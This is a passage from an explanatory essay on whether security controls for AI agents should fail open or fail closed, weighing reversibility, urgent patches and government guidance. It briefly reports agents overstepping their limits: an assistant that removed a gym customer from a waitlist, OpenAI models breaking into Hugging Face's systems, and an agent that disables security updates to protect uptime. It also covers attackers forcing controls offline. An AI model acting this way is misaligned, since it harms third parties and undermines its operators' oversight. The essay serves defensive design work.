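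Kaczorowski and colleagues suggest starting a rollout with the easiest users when the organization still needs convincing, and with the hardest when its leaders already support the change, because the hardest users reveal the most faults. For an agent control, the hardest users might be a team with unusual deployment tools.

If the trial goes badly, the team needs to roll back to the previous rule quickly. Automation can do this faster than a person, but it can also remove protection from the whole fleet by mistake. Google recommends a change budget, which limits how much automation may change before a person has to decide. For instance, the system could restore the old rule for 5% of agents by itself and require an engineer's approval for the rest.

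#### When the protection is urgent

During an attack, each of these precautions helps the attacker. Observe-only mode leaves everyone exposed, a 1% release leaves the other 99% exposed, and a rollback reopens a vulnerability that attackers may already know about. Rushing a fix is also dangerous. In December 2025, a secondary change made during an urgent fix caused an outage at Cloudflare.

Kaczorowski and colleagues still advise releasing urgent patches gradually, but over hours or days. They describe Google's response to Shellshock, a flaw in a common command-line program that let attackers run their own code. The flaw became public on September 24, 2014, and attacks began the same day. Google judged a huge number of its production servers to be at low risk and patched them automatically after testing, much faster than usual. It judged many employee workstations to be at higher risk, and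 these were also easy to patch quickly. A small number of non-standard machines were at high risk and needed manual work.

Repairing the most exposed systems first gives a company most of the protection early without changing everything at once. For agents, these would be the ones that read text from strangers and can also send data out. The company can also restrict access to the vulnerable part while it tests the repair, which stops some legitimate work, but only until the tests are done.

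### Choosing by what can be undone

When a control can't reach a decision, the comparison becomes simpler. Failing open is cheaper on average if

p × L < w

where p is the probability that the unchecked action is harmful and the control would have stopped it, L is the loss that remains after any repair, and w is the cost of waiting. Reversibility matters because it reduces L.

Suppose the control is down for an hour, waiting costs $5 of agent time, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. These figures are invented too.

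| Action | Loss that remains after repair | Expected loss if unchecked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | $10 | $0.001 | Fail open |
| Send data to a new outside address | $100,000 | $10 | Fail closed |
| Delete a database that has no backup | $5 million | $500 | Fail closed |
| Delete a database that has a tested backup | $20,000 | $2 | Fail open, narrowly |

Reading a file changes nothing, and 200 reads in the hour would add only 20 cents of expected loss. The loss stays that low only while the agent can't send the contents anywhere, so letting reads through is safe largely because sending fails closed. Files that contain passwords need stricter treatment, since the agent could use a password without sending it to anyone.

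Nobody can recall data once it has left the company. The agent can prepare the message and hold it until the control is working again, and the delay usually does little harm.

For the database, a tested backup reduces the expected loss from $500 to $2. Because the margin is so narrow and the probability is only a guess, most companies would sensibly wait anyway. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. A company could also make deletion reversible. If "delete" hides the database for a week before erasing it, a mistake causes an interruption rather than data loss.

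An action that seems trivial can be irreversible for the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant booked beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The gym's staff might have been able to undo it, so whoever classifies actions has to ask who can reverse them and how soon.

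Official guidance on agents uses similar criteria. According to IMDA, a Singapore government agency, an agent's risk depends partly on the scope of its actions, whether they are reversible, and how independently it works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that a person approve actions where errors would be serious, such as connecting to outside networks or deleting critical records.

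The same guidance tells organizations to have agents stop and ask when uncertain, but also to keep them partly working when some functions fail. Organizations can do both by deciding for each kind of action whether the agent should stop or continue. For example, an agent can keep reading and drafting while its outgoing messages wait.

American agencies recommend a stricter approach for the most capable agents in training. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports on guidance of October 16, 2026, which calls for shutdown policies that cover failed controls and monitors that are down. Operators should check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. A shutdown also stops harmless work, but without a monitor the operator may not be able to tell which work is harmless.

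### When the numbers are unreliable

The number of harmful attempts is usually the least certain figure in the comparison. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that information about threats to agents is still developing and that existing tests only partly reflect real conditions. Past incidents may also be a poor guide, because both attackers and agents change. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that, under the October guidance, operators should expect highly capable agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

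A company can partly avoid this problem by calculating how many attempts would justify the control. In the example, that is about 21 a year if a block causes a 30-second delay and about 170 if it ends a session. A company that expects between 30 and 100 attempts a year doesn't need a better estimate. It should use the control if agents recover quickly from blocks, and otherwise improve recovery first.

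This method works less well when a rare disaster dominates the total. Suppose the control would also stop 80% of disasters that cost $500 million each. If one would otherwise happen every hundred years, the control prevents another $4 million of harm a year on average, enough to justify even the version that ends sessions. If one would happen every thousand years, it prevents another $400,000 a year, which is not enough to justify that version. No company has records that could distinguish these two rates. A low average loss is also little reassurance to a company that a single loss would destroy, as happened to Code Spaces.

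Limiting the size of such a loss is often easier than estimating its probability. Separate backups and narrower permissions reduce the worst-case loss, however rarely it occurs. Security controls can also cause rare disasters, as CrowdStrike's update did, so a company that accounts for unlikely attacks should account for unlikely control failures too.

Attackers can also deliberately cause a control to fail, which undermines any calculation based on random outages. In the example, nine hours of failing closed cost $90,000 a year. If the control failed open instead, random outages would coincide with only about 0.1% of the harmful attempts, and the expected loss would be about $800. But if attackers were behind all the attempts and could bring the control down at will, the loss could reach $800,000. Failing closed prevents that loss but lets the same attackers stop the fleet's work.

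Making the control harder to overload helps in both cases. Google recommends rejecting invalid requests before doing resource-intensive work on them, and dropping the least important requests under heavy load so that the service doesn't crash. An overloaded control could stop checking ordinary file reads so that it can keep checking outgoing data and deletions. Google also prefers servers to detect their own faults, because an attacker might fake an outside signal to force a whole fleet offline.

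### Limits that no saving can override

Some harms should not be weighed against a control's failures at all. Google gives the example of a contacts application. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the service runs. But if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair, because exposing private data could destroy users' trust.

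A company weighing a control also tends to leave out losses that fall on others, which economists call externalities. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI weighed its risks. A firm that counts only its own losses will choose weaker controls than it would if it had to pay for all the damage, so laws and fixed rules have to make up some of the difference.

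The Australian Signals Directorate recommends constraints that agents can't override, including a ban on changing their own privileges. It also wants system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise the agent might make the tradeoff between security and reliability itself. In the directorate's example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST, the American standards agency, similarly wants an agent's permissions kept separate from its decisions about what to try.

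The list of absolute limits should be short, because each one has to fail closed however harmful the delay is. Each limit also requires the company to keep the control available. A company that never lets an agent delete customer records without approval, for example, needs someone who can approve deletions at night, or has to accept that the work will wait until morning.
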